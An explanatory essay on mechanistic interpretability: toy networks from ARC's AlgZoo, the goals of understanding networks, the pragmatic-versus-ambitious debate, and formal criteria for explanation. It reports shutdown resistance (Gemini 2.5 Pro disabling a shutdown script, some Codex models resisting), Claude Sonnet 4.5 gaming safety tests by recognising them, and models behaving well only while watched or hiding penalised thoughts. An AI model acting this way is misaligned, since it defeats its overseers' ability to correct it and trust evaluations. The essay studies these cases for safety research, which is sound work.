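# What it takes to understand a trained neural network: the goals, and the mathematical statements that would meet them

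## What is known about a trained network, and what is not

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function, then run a training procedure that gradually changes the weights until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms from the trained network.

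Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every weight, run the network on any input and record every number it computes along the way. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. So when people say that nobody understands a network, they can't mean that data is missing. Explaining what they do mean takes a few definitions, and a network small enough to run with pencil and paper will help.

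### A network small enough to run by hand

The smallest piece of a network is the unit, or neuron. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a weighted sum followed by a fixed non-linear function $g$:

$$a = g(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $w_i$ are weights, and $b$ is a constant called the bias, which training also sets and which counts as a weight from here on. The result $a$ is the unit's activation. A common choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units that work side by side form a layer, and each layer takes the activations of the one before it as its inputs. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Without $g$, depth would be pointless, because two purely linear layers multiply out to a single linear layer with different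 weights, as Jurafsky and Martin show.

The architecture is the number of units, how they connect, and which $g$ they use, all of which the engineers settle before training. The list of all the weights is denoted $\theta$, and the network's output on input $x$ is $f_\theta(x)$. Once training stops, $\theta$ no longer changes and $f_\theta$ is an ordinary function.

The example comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, published in 2026 as test cases for interpretability. The task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. With a sequence of two numbers, that is just the position of the smaller one. The network takes the numbers one at a time and applies the same weights at each step, which makes it a recurrent network. Between steps it keeps two activations, the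 hidden state $h$, which starts at $(0,0)$. When the number $x$ arrives, the hidden state becomes

$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h + W^{hi}x),$$

and after the last number the output is $W^{oh}h$, a pair of scores called logits. The position with the higher logit is the answer. ARC gives one version with weights that its researchers chose by hand. For a hidden state $h=(h_1,h_2)$, its three matrices act like this:

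$$W^{hh}h=(-h_1+h_2,\ h_1-h_2),\quad W^{hi}x=(x,\ -x),\quad W^{oh}h=(h_1-h_2,\ -h_1+h_2)$$

The weights are the coefficients, each 1 or −1, with two in $W^{hi}$ and four in each of the other matrices. These ten numbers make up all of $\theta$. For the input $(3,1)$, the hidden state after the 3 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3,-3)=(3,0)$. When the 1 arrives, $W^{hh}$ turns $(3,0)$ into $(-3,3)$, the new input adds $(1,-1)$, and ReLU turns the sum $(-2,2)$ into $(0,2)$. The logits are then $(0-2,\ 0+2)=(-2,2)$. The second position has the higher score, which is correct because the second number is smaller.

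Training needs a measure of how bad an output is, called the loss. The usual loss for tasks like this converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. Here that probability is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{-2})\approx 0.982$, so the loss is about 0.018. A training run starts from small random weights. For each batch of examples in turn, it computes the average loss, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that average, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure scores the function only on its answers, not on how it arrives at them.

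ARC also trained a network of exactly this shape. It too has ten weights, though not such tidy ones, and it gives the wrong answer on roughly one pair in 13,000. A figure like that presupposes some way of picking pairs. The input distribution $D$ is the probability distribution over inputs that a statement is about; in this case, ARC draws each number independently from a standard normal distribution. Accuracy is an average over $D$:

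$$A=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x)\text{ is right}\}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same weights can have a different accuracy with a different $D$.

### The weight list and the sampled accuracy

We can make two statements about almost any network without doing any research. One is the list of its weights, which together with the architecture completely describes the function the network computes.

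But the list of weights does little to answer most questions about the network. A larger network of the same family in ARC's collection has 16 hidden units and finds the second-largest of ten numbers. It has 432 weights (16 + 256 + 160), few enough to print on one page, and is right on 95.3% of random sequences. ARC's researchers say they failed to fully understand it despite substantial effort. The largest network in the collection that they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

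The handmade network makes it easy to see what the list lacks, because there someone can supply it. Call the two inputs $p$ and $q$. After $p$, the hidden state is $(\mathrm{ReLU}(p),\mathrm{ReLU}(-p))$, the positive and negative parts of $p$. The matrix $W^{hh}$ recombines these into $(-p,\,p)$, whatever the sign of $p$. Adding $q$ and $-q$ gives $(q-p,\ p-q)$, and after ReLU and the output matrix the logits are exactly $(q-p,\ p-q)$. The first logit is higher exactly when $p$ is smaller. So the network subtracts, and the sign of the difference gives the answer. All of this follows from the ten weights as a theorem follows from axioms, but somebody still had to derive it. Nobody has managed a comparable derivation for the 432-weight network, and some researchers suspect that no short one exists for large networks.

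The list of weights also contains details that don't affect the function. If we multiply every weight leading into a hidden unit by 5, divide every weight leading out of it by 5, and leave the unit's connection to itself unchanged, the network's outputs stay the same, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Infinitely many different lists therefore describe the same function, and the size of a single weight may mean very little on its own. ARC uses this freedom to tidy up trained networks before studying them.

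The other ready-made statement is an accuracy that someone has measured by sampling. Draw $N$ inputs at random from $D$, run the network on each, and report the fraction it gets right. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call this by far the most common way to estimate an expected loss in machine learning, and the same method works for the average of any other output. How far off it will be follows from a basic fact of statistics: the average of $N$ independent draws has a variance $N$ times smaller than a single draw. ARC's *Competing with sampling* puts this in terms of a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs,

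$$\text{expected squared error} = \varepsilon^2\cdot \mathrm{Var}_{x\sim D}[\text{output}].$$

For the 432-weight network, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means 10,000 random sequences. The output here is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and its variance is $0.953\times0.047\approx0.045$. The expected squared error is therefore about $0.0001\times0.045 = 0.0000045$. Its square root is about 0.002, so a measured accuracy will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many sequences.

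That calculation does not involve the number of weights. Each run takes more computation in a bigger network, scaling roughly as $n^2$ for layers of $n$ units in the networks that Wu and colleagues study, but the number of runs needed for a given error depends only on the variance. This is why sampling is so hard to beat. However, sampling follows the same procedure for every function, so it makes no use of how any particular function works.

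A random guess among ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so luck can't explain 95% accuracy on 10,000 sequences, and something in the weights must be responsible. ARC writes that sampling lets one infer that a reason exists "without learning anything about the reason".

That matters most when the input distribution changes. The trained ten-weight network's errors all lie in a thin sliver of inputs whose two numbers are almost equal. On a distribution confined to that sliver, the same network would have zero accuracy. The measured error rate of one in 13,000 doesn't reveal this, because it applies only to standard normal inputs. For a toy network, this restriction is harmless. Wu and colleagues list board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where one can specify the input distribution formally. For a chatbot, the distribution of interest is whatever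 people will type next year, and any test set is a sample from a different distribution.

### Circuits, features and interventions

Most attempts to say more than these two statements involve examining the numbers inside the network. A circuit is a part of a network that, according to whoever proposes it, produces one particular behaviour. The 432-weight network contains a small one. ARC noticed that two of its 16 hidden units, numbers 2 and 4, receive almost no input from the other 14. After each step, unit 2 holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it does not. Both units treat negative numbers as zero. The sum of their activations is the running maximum, which the next step uses in the same way.

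"The largest number so far" is an example of a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation that some internal quantity tracks. Researchers use the word constantly, but nobody has defined it precisely, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that satisfying formal definitions are elusive. One difficulty is that a single unit in a larger network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in patterns of activation across many units and must then decide which patterns count as features.

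Researchers can test such ideas with an intervention, in which they run the network, change an internal value partway through, and check what happens to the output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model prompted with "the capital of France is". If researchers overwrite some of its activations with those from the same prompt about Italy, and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, then the overwritten values carried the information that distinguishes the two countries. They need not have carried the information that the answer is a city, because the two prompts have that in common.

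An ablation is an intervention that removes a value, usually by setting it to zero, or replaces it with something uninformative. On the input $(3,1)$, the handmade network's final hidden state is $(0,2)$. Setting the second unit to zero there makes the logits $(0,0)$, a tie, so on this input the network depends completely on that unit. On $(1,3)$, the final hidden state is $(2,0)$, and the same ablation changes nothing. A value of zero can still carry information. Setting the whole hidden state to zero after the first number makes the network compare the second number with 0, because $(0,0)$ is also the state that a first number of 0 would have left.

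### One input, an average, all inputs, rare inputs

The two ablations lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit because each was done on a single input. Any claim about a network applies to some set of inputs, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one set to support a claim about another.

We can check a claim about one input, such as $f_\theta(3,1)=(-2,2)$, by running the network once, but the result implies nothing about other inputs. Sampling works well for measuring an average over $D$, such as an accuracy of 95.3%.

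A claim about all inputs has the form "for every $x$ in some set, $f_\theta(x)$ has this property". The subtraction argument above proves such a claim for the handmade network, which is right on every pair of unequal numbers. Sampling could not have proved it, because there are infinitely many pairs and any untested pair could be a counterexample. If the number of inputs is finite, one can in principle test them all, but 100-bit inputs would require $2^{100}$ runs. The trained version picks the smaller number more than 99.99% of the time, but not always, so a true statement about all inputs needs an exception for near-ties. Finding the right exception required analyzing the weights.

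Claims about rare inputs are formally claims about an average, namely the probability under $D$ of some unusual event. They need separate treatment because sampling, which works well for averages in general, works poorly for these. The trained ten-weight network makes one error in 13,000 pairs, so a test on 10,000 random pairs has about a 46% chance of finding no errors. The sampling rule still holds, but the typical sampling error it gives, about 0.009 percentage points, is larger than the true error rate of 0.008%. Estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 1.3 million runs, and the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the event's probability. For an event with probability $10^{-18}$, ARC estimates that roughly $10^{18}$ samples would be needed.

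A rare error on the toy task does no harm. ARC is concerned about AI systems that would do something catastrophic on a very small share of their inputs. Such a system could perform very well on average and still cause a disaster that no feasible amount of testing would reveal.

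## What people want to understand networks for

Some people want to understand a network because they fear a rare catastrophe, but many have other reasons. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the research of the time and found five kinds of reason for wanting interpretable models. Some researchers wanted grounds for trusting a model, and some hoped its internals would hint at causes in the world, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Others wanted to know whether it would still work when conditions changed, to get more information from it than its answer alone, or to check that its decisions were fair. Lipton called these motives "diverse and occasionally discordant" and concluded that the word interpretability refers to several different ideas.

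He did find that they all call for something a test score leaves out, since anyone satisfied with the score would need only the model's predictions and the right answers. One of his examples is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which was correct in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who gets aggressive treatment, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

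People now want to understand much larger networks, and their goals have shifted somewhat. The important parts of each goal are the question to be answered, the inputs that question covers, and who or what must be able to use the answer.

### Explaining a model's behaviour as a whole

The most demanding goal is to explain how a network produces its output on every input. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, gave a safety reason for wanting such an explanation in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), which responded to a call for interpretability proposals from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He was very scared of a powerful AI deliberately doing something destructive that no one wanted. Such a model might behave well in training only because people were watching, then do harm once they deployed it. Tests of behaviour can't distinguish it from a harmless model if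 both pass. Christiano doubted that this failure would surprise people if they had a reasonably complete story of how the network was thinking, but he was less sure that a warning would be enough to get them to fix the problem.

This goal covers inputs that nobody has tried, including ones unlike anything in training. It is also unclear who would use the answer, since nobody could keep a full account of a large model in mind. Christiano expected that people could eventually automate the steps a human takes to understand a network, efficiently enough for the largest models. He hoped for an algorithm that people fully understand and that achieves the same loss as the network, and did not expect simple explanations of single neurons. The subtraction rule for the ten-weight handmade network is an algorithm of this kind. However, loss is an average, so an algorithm could closely match a network's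 loss and still differ from it on the rare inputs that worried him.

### Explaining a smaller phenomenon

Christiano nevertheless recommended starting with tiny parts of networks and not worrying about scale. He thought the field's bottleneck was that researchers almost never understood any part well, so there was little understanding to scale up. His test for understanding a part was whether researchers could replace it with their own code without making the network worse.

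A smaller phenomenon can also be one puzzling behaviour of a large model, and someone may need the explanation soon. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Google DeepMind. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a list of maths problems and had been told that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing the list. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it. A safety team needs to know whether this is self-preservation, because that would be a reason to raise the alarm.

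The team started by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Gemini seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining any activations. The explanation covers one model and one family of prompts. Follow-up work by Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

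When a bank's model rejects someone's loan application, that person wants an explanation for a single input, their own. Lipton discusses European Union rules, new at the time, which he took to offer people a right to an explanation and a way to contest the decision. He argues that such an explanation must rest on claims that could turn out false, and that the person must have a way to challenge them.

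### Justifying trust before deployment

Lipton also points out that "trust" can mean several things. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a good test result is enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means being comfortable handing over control, it matters which inputs the model gets wrong as well as how many. People lose nothing by relying on a model that fails only where they would fail too, but they still need to supervise one that fails on cases they find easy.

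For a developer about to release a model, the question is usually whether it will ever do something unacceptable. Let $B$ be the set of outputs that nobody could accept and $D'$ the distribution of inputs the model will meet after release. The developer would like to know that

$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}\big[f_\theta(x)\in B\big]\le p$$

for some very small $p$. If users send a billion prompts, even $p=10^{-9}$ allows one such output on average. Nor can anyone write down $D'$ in advance.

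The inequality, however, concerns only one property of the network. It could hold, and someone could have good grounds for believing it, without anyone understanding the rest of the network's behaviour. If a program can check the argument for it, perhaps no human needs to follow every step. Release teams, auditors and regulators would act on the result, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that they need summaries of the whole system. It also describes the problem of credibly claiming that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as largely unsolved, even when the model's weights are public.

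Nanda is sceptical that anyone will solve it. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that safety researchers in any area shouldn't promise confidence that a model isn't deceptive. He would be happy with a method that detects deception with medium reliability, used alongside other safeguards.

### Finding and repairing faults

An engineer with a misbehaving model wants to know what causes the fault and what change would remove it. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the model goes wrong. A perfect repair would be a new set of weights $\theta'$ such that

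$$f_{\theta'}(x)\ \text{is right for } x\in F,\qquad f_{\theta'}(x)=f_\theta(x)\ \text{for all other } x.$$

Engineers can test the condition on $F$ directly if they have a fair sample of the failures. Repairs that fail tend to violate the condition on all other inputs, which covers nearly everything the model does.

Nanda gave Wiblin an example from research by David Bau's group, which changed a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed thorough, because when asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which nobody had trained it to do. But later work found side effects. If a user mentions loving the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answers Rome. Nanda's explanation is that the edit left the old fact in place and added a new one that suppressed it. He thinks most attempts to make models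 forget dangerous knowledge work the same way. That may be acceptable in a product that the developer controls, but anyone with the weights can undo the suppression fairly easily.

People who want to understand a network in order to fix it should also consider easier remedies. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which rewording the prompt or training the model a little further often changed its behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. They also cite a success in robot learning, where researchers estimated how each training demonstration affected the robot's performance, removed the harmful ones, and matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the data.

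### Learning about the world from a model

Sometimes people want to learn what a network has learned and have little interest in the network itself. AlphaZero learned by itself to play chess better than any human. Orgad and colleagues report that Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from its internals that were new to chess players and taught them to grandmasters. Such an answer is meant for human experts, so a person must be able to learn it. A player can also test a concept at the board without consulting the network.

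Faithfulness to the network matters less for this goal. An account that misdescribes how AlphaZero computes its moves might still teach a player something true about chess. Lipton similarly notes that a diagnostic model can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if they reveal nothing about how the model works. A faithful account can also mislead. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" correctly describes the pneumonia model, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma would harm patients. Lipton therefore treats what people infer from a model as hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment.

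The table compares the five goals.

| Goal | Question | Scope | Form of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain behaviour as a whole | How does the network get from any input to its output? | All inputs, including untried ones | An algorithm that people understand, with evidence that the network computes its outputs the same way |
| Explain a smaller phenomenon | Why does this part or this behaviour come out as it does? | The inputs on which it occurs, sometimes only one | A causal account that predicts the effect of changing the prompt or an internal value |
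| Justify trust before deployment | Will the model ever do something unacceptable? | Everything it will meet after release | A bound on the probability of one kind of output |
| Find and repair faults | What causes the fault, and what change removes it? | The faulty inputs, plus all the inputs that should stay as they were | A specific change, with evidence about its effect on both sets |
| Learn about the world | What has the model picked up that people don't know? | The subject matter, such as chess or disease | A claim about the world that people can test without the network |

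### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to try to explain whole models now. Those who favour ambitious interpretability want near-complete understanding of a network, while those who favour pragmatic interpretability want measurable gains on practical tasks and accept whatever degree of understanding that takes. Two posts published in the first week of December 2025 set out these positions.

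*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up on complete reverse-engineering. Nanda had been moving that way since at least July, when he told Wiblin that he had gone from expecting a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" to expecting a high chance of a "medium big deal". The team wants AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in every area, to go well. Some of its projects now start from an intermediate goal that would help with this, and then choose a proxy task, an objective test on present-day models that would show progress towards the goal. Others start from curiosity about a promising setting, and the researchers look for a proxy task afterwards to check what they think they have found. Nanda and colleagues say they insist on such tests because researchers find it easy to fool themselves.

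Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0%. But Sonnet had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic then used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to or subtracted from a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. When they subtracted the vector for "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to understand how Sonnet recognized tests to do this, and they understood very little about it.

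That is a real gain, though the 8% is an imperfect measurement. The steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Nanda and colleagues also mention that the vector might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal, though they doubt this happened.

The team's other evidence is its own disappointing work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mainly by how accurately they reproduced the activations. The error fell, but nobody could say how low it needed to be or what a lower error made possible. The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier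 built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. However, sparse autoencoders were useful for discovering things in a model that nobody had thought to look for.

Nanda and colleagues give several reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering looks out of reach. The approximation error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Current models also write long chains of thought, with a random choice at every word, and use outside tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what produces the behaviour. The team wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, but thinks the people doing it should have to show results on tasks like everyone else.

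### The case for ambitious interpretability

Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements. Each printed message gives a few bits of information, and together they can mislead. A programmer who opens a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when a model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, for example when the model may be scheming.

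Gao's other argument is about how long a result stays useful. AGI will probably look very different from current models, and if nobody knows why a safety technique works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. People who understand why it works have a better chance of carrying it over to new systems, or at least of noticing that it is about to fail. Gao says many pragmatic techniques will definitely break at some point and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

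Gao also argues that ambitious work can measure its progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from a written explanation of the feature, and see how much worse the model gets. They can also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, and Gao concludes that the field should use looser tests for now and tighten them as methods improve.

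Gao compares two circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. At 64 channels per head, the explanation used over 1,500 channels, and it left out other parts of the network entirely. Gao and his colleagues now explain behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they do this in models they train from scratch to have few connections, so the comparison is loose, as Gao admits. He only guesses that the method will extend to existing models. Even in the specially trained ones, a neuron picked at random is much harder to interpret than those in the circuits they chose to isolate. So far, the evidence shows that one can build a network with some very readable parts. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such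 networks will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable models.

### Objections, and where the dispute stands

A reader of Gao's post asked what full understanding would consist of. The reader argued that no person can keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering a single question about it with certainty is no easier, because one would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns the answer. If the aim is just a more robust answer than other methods give, the reader didn't see why it should count as ambitious. Gao had already allowed that full understanding might not be possible, and his case rests on how large the payoff would be if it is possible.

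Another reader defended him, arguing that if developers use a detection method to decide how to train a model, they create pressure towards models that escape the method. Christiano had made much the same point in 2021, when he predicted that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would produce models that hid any thoughts developers penalized. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and might let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of its visible signs. This is plausible, but nobody can test it yet because nobody understands any large model that well.

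Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a broader complaint in a comment on the pragmatic post. He argued that asking in advance how work will be useful within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have passed such a test. Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Interpretability research offers some evidence for Ngo's view. Potts (2025) notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a rival type of network. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce a disproportionate share of breakthroughs. They think too many people in the field already prefer it, though they find it hard to tell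 how many are attempting complete reverse-engineering.

The discussion in 2026 was more conciliatory. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge its findings by whether they lead to decisions people would not otherwise have made, and to compare its methods with ordinary methods such as prompting. They don't ask this of every paper, and they accept Bau's argument that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count the ambitious and pragmatic approaches among six research programmes and say that none is best for every purpose. They add that models designed to be readable, like Gao's, blur the distinction between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches.

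Their survey also attributes to the ambitious side the view that partial understanding cannot guarantee safety. Gao makes a weaker claim, that understanding makes a safety technique more likely to keep working. Given that weaker claim, much of the disagreement is about how soon research should produce useful results. Nanda and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years and favour work that would be useful in that period. The reader who raised concealment calls an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

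Both sides are also vague about what would count as success. Gao acknowledges that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding. Nanda and colleagues count a correct prediction about an intervention as evidence of understanding a phenomenon. The Eiffel Tower edit is a reason to be cautious about such evidence, because it changed the model's answers to related questions as a real change of belief would, yet the old fact was still in the model.

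## When a true statement counts as an explanation

A network's weights and architecture together describe exactly what it computes, and hardly anyone would call that description an explanation. So truth is not enough, and anyone who wants to know whether researchers have understood a network needs some further criterion. Several groups have proposed one. Four awkward cases bring out how the proposals differ:

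- A lookup table. If a network's input is 20 yes-or-no answers, a table of $2^{20}$ rows, about a million, can list its output for every possible input.
- A decision tree with a billion nodes. A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question, until the tree reaches an output. Here the tree is itself the model that people want to understand, so nobody can complain that it misdescribes the computation.
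- A fluent rationale that doesn't describe the computation. Someone might claim that ARC's handmade ten-weight network sorts its two numbers and then reports where the smaller one came from. That predicts every answer correctly, but the network subtracts and never sorts anything.
- A correct formal explanation that no human can read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that every network has one. The complete record of the arithmetic it does on an input $x$ is a formal proof that $f_\theta(x)=y$. In a model with 100 billion weights, the record runs to roughly 100 billion multiplications per word.

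### Following the calculation by hand

Lipton calls the strictest standard simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. He ties this to being able to contemplate the entire model at once, but a person can follow a single prediction of a large decision tree without being able to take in the whole tree. A balanced tree with just over a billion nodes has 30 levels, so one prediction takes 29 questions. At ten seconds a question, that is about five minutes. Reading all the nodes at one per second would take 34 years. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one limiting the size of the model and the other limiting the work needed for a single prediction. The billion-node tree meets only the second, as does a lookup table used as a model.

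He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thinks human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. It follows that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

I think simulatability also lets in too much if working through a network's arithmetic counts as simulating it. ARC's 432-weight network does 2,880 multiplications on a sequence of ten numbers. Someone with a calculator, taking ten seconds for each, could simulate the network on that input in eight hours. They would still not know why it finds the second-largest number, which ARC's researchers could not work out either.

 

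The missing requirement may be what Lipton calls decomposability, meaning that each part of the model has its own intuitive explanation. He warns against accepting this notion too readily. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Someone who reads that weight as the effect of vaccination would have an intuitive explanation that could be wrong.

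The fluent rationale fails simulatability because its steps are not the model's steps. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues that produces such rationales by design. One model learned to play a game, and a second learned to put the first one's strategy into words. The second model was scored on how closely its text resembled explanations that human players had given earlier, so training did not reward it for describing the first model's decisions correctly. People's explanations may be no more accurate. Lipton notes that when staff attribute admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", this often disguises discrimination.

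### Being able to do something with the knowledge

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. The lookup table doesn't meet this definition because it contains no knowledge of mechanisms, though it allows perfect prediction. The sorting story doesn't meet it either, because its claim about the mechanism is false and therefore isn't knowledge, however well it predicts.

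This definition is harder to apply to the formal record. Anyone who has the weights can predict the output on any input by running the network, and the weights are, in a sense, the mechanism. If having them counts as knowledge of mechanisms, everyone who downloads a model understands it. Otherwise, we need a criterion for which facts about the weights count. The word "or" also makes the definition easy to satisfy. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would satisfy it, though the researchers knew very little about how the model recognized tests.

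Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, treat understanding as a collection of abilities that a person has with regard to a system. They sort these abilities into six clusters: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. In their example, an AI system ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant needs to understand one output, the hiring manager may need to know how the system uses information about applicants, and a developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code implements its decisions.

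One reason for choosing abilities is that researchers can measure them, whereas people's own sense of understanding is unreliable. Speith and colleagues cite the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to produce diagrams explaining everyday objects and found that people had systematically overestimated their understanding. Someone who believes the sorting story would probably feel that they understood the network. They would predict its answers well and explain it fluently, but would go wrong when asked what a change to the hidden state would do. A lookup table would help them predict answers but do little else. The formal record gives a person no abilities unless they also have a program that can use it.

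### Inference equivariance

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that existing definitions give no formal way to test whether a model is interpretable. They propose a definition that starts from prediction and expresses it as an equation.

Take a model $f$ and a particular user. The user can reason with some class of mental models, for example linear ones. A translation $\tau_X$ puts the model's inputs into the user's terms, and another, $\tau_Y$, does the same for its outputs. The model satisfies inference equivariance for this user if the class contains a mental model $m$ such that

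$$\tau_Y\big(f(x)\big)=m\big(\tau_X(x)\big)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

Running the model and translating its output must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user predict from the translation. Barbiero and colleagues state this condition for models that output probabilities, so both results are probability distributions.

For the handmade network, let $\tau_X$ turn the input $(3,1)$ into "the first number is 3, the second is 1", and let $\tau_Y$ turn the logits into the position of the higher logit. The mental model $m$ is "name the position of the smaller number". On $(3,1)$ the network outputs $(-2,2)$, which translates to "second", and the user also predicts "second". The two routes agree on every pair of unequal numbers, so the network satisfies the condition for anyone who can compare two numbers. The trained ten-weight network doesn't satisfy it with the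 same $m$, because the routes disagree on some pairs of nearly equal numbers.

Barbiero and colleagues call correct prediction "essential (but not enough)", and add three more conditions to deal with problems it leaves. One problem is the cost of checking every input, which is out of reach even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Their remedy, information invariance, is to replace the input $X$ with a much smaller summary $Z$ that keeps everything relevant to the output $Y$:

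$$I(Y;X\mid Z)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and the equation means that once we know $Z$, the rest of the input adds nothing to our knowledge of $Y$. The sign of $q-p$ is such a summary for the handmade network's answer.

Concept-closure invariance also requires a translation to preserve meaning. Otherwise, $\tau_Y$ could turn every output into the same word, and the equation would hold for any model. Translating "black" as "noir" meets this requirement because the two words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" does not.

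The last condition, structural invariance, requires that the model belong to a class the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate it with a model that probably outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. A student can reason only with linear scores $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$. For any such score, the values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same sum as the values at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so no linear score can be low on one pair and high on the other. A researcher who can also reason with the term $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ can match the model exactly. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. By this standard, the billion-node tree is presumably interpretable to nobody, because a user would have to be able to reason with trees of that size.

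The example also shows a weakness. The model's formula contains the product $x_1x_2$ and the researcher's contains a maximum. These are different calculations, but they agree on all four inputs, which is enough for Barbiero and colleagues. By that standard, the sorting story also satisfies inference equivariance. They expect faithfulness to follow from the condition on translations, but that condition restricts what the words refer to without restricting the order of the calculation. They hypothesize that four conditions suffice and call on other researchers to validate this.

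### Matching the computation

A criterion must examine the intermediate steps to rule out the sorting story. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the most detailed criterion of this kind. They call an explanation valid if it meets four conditions, and define mechanistic interpretability as the search for valid explanations.

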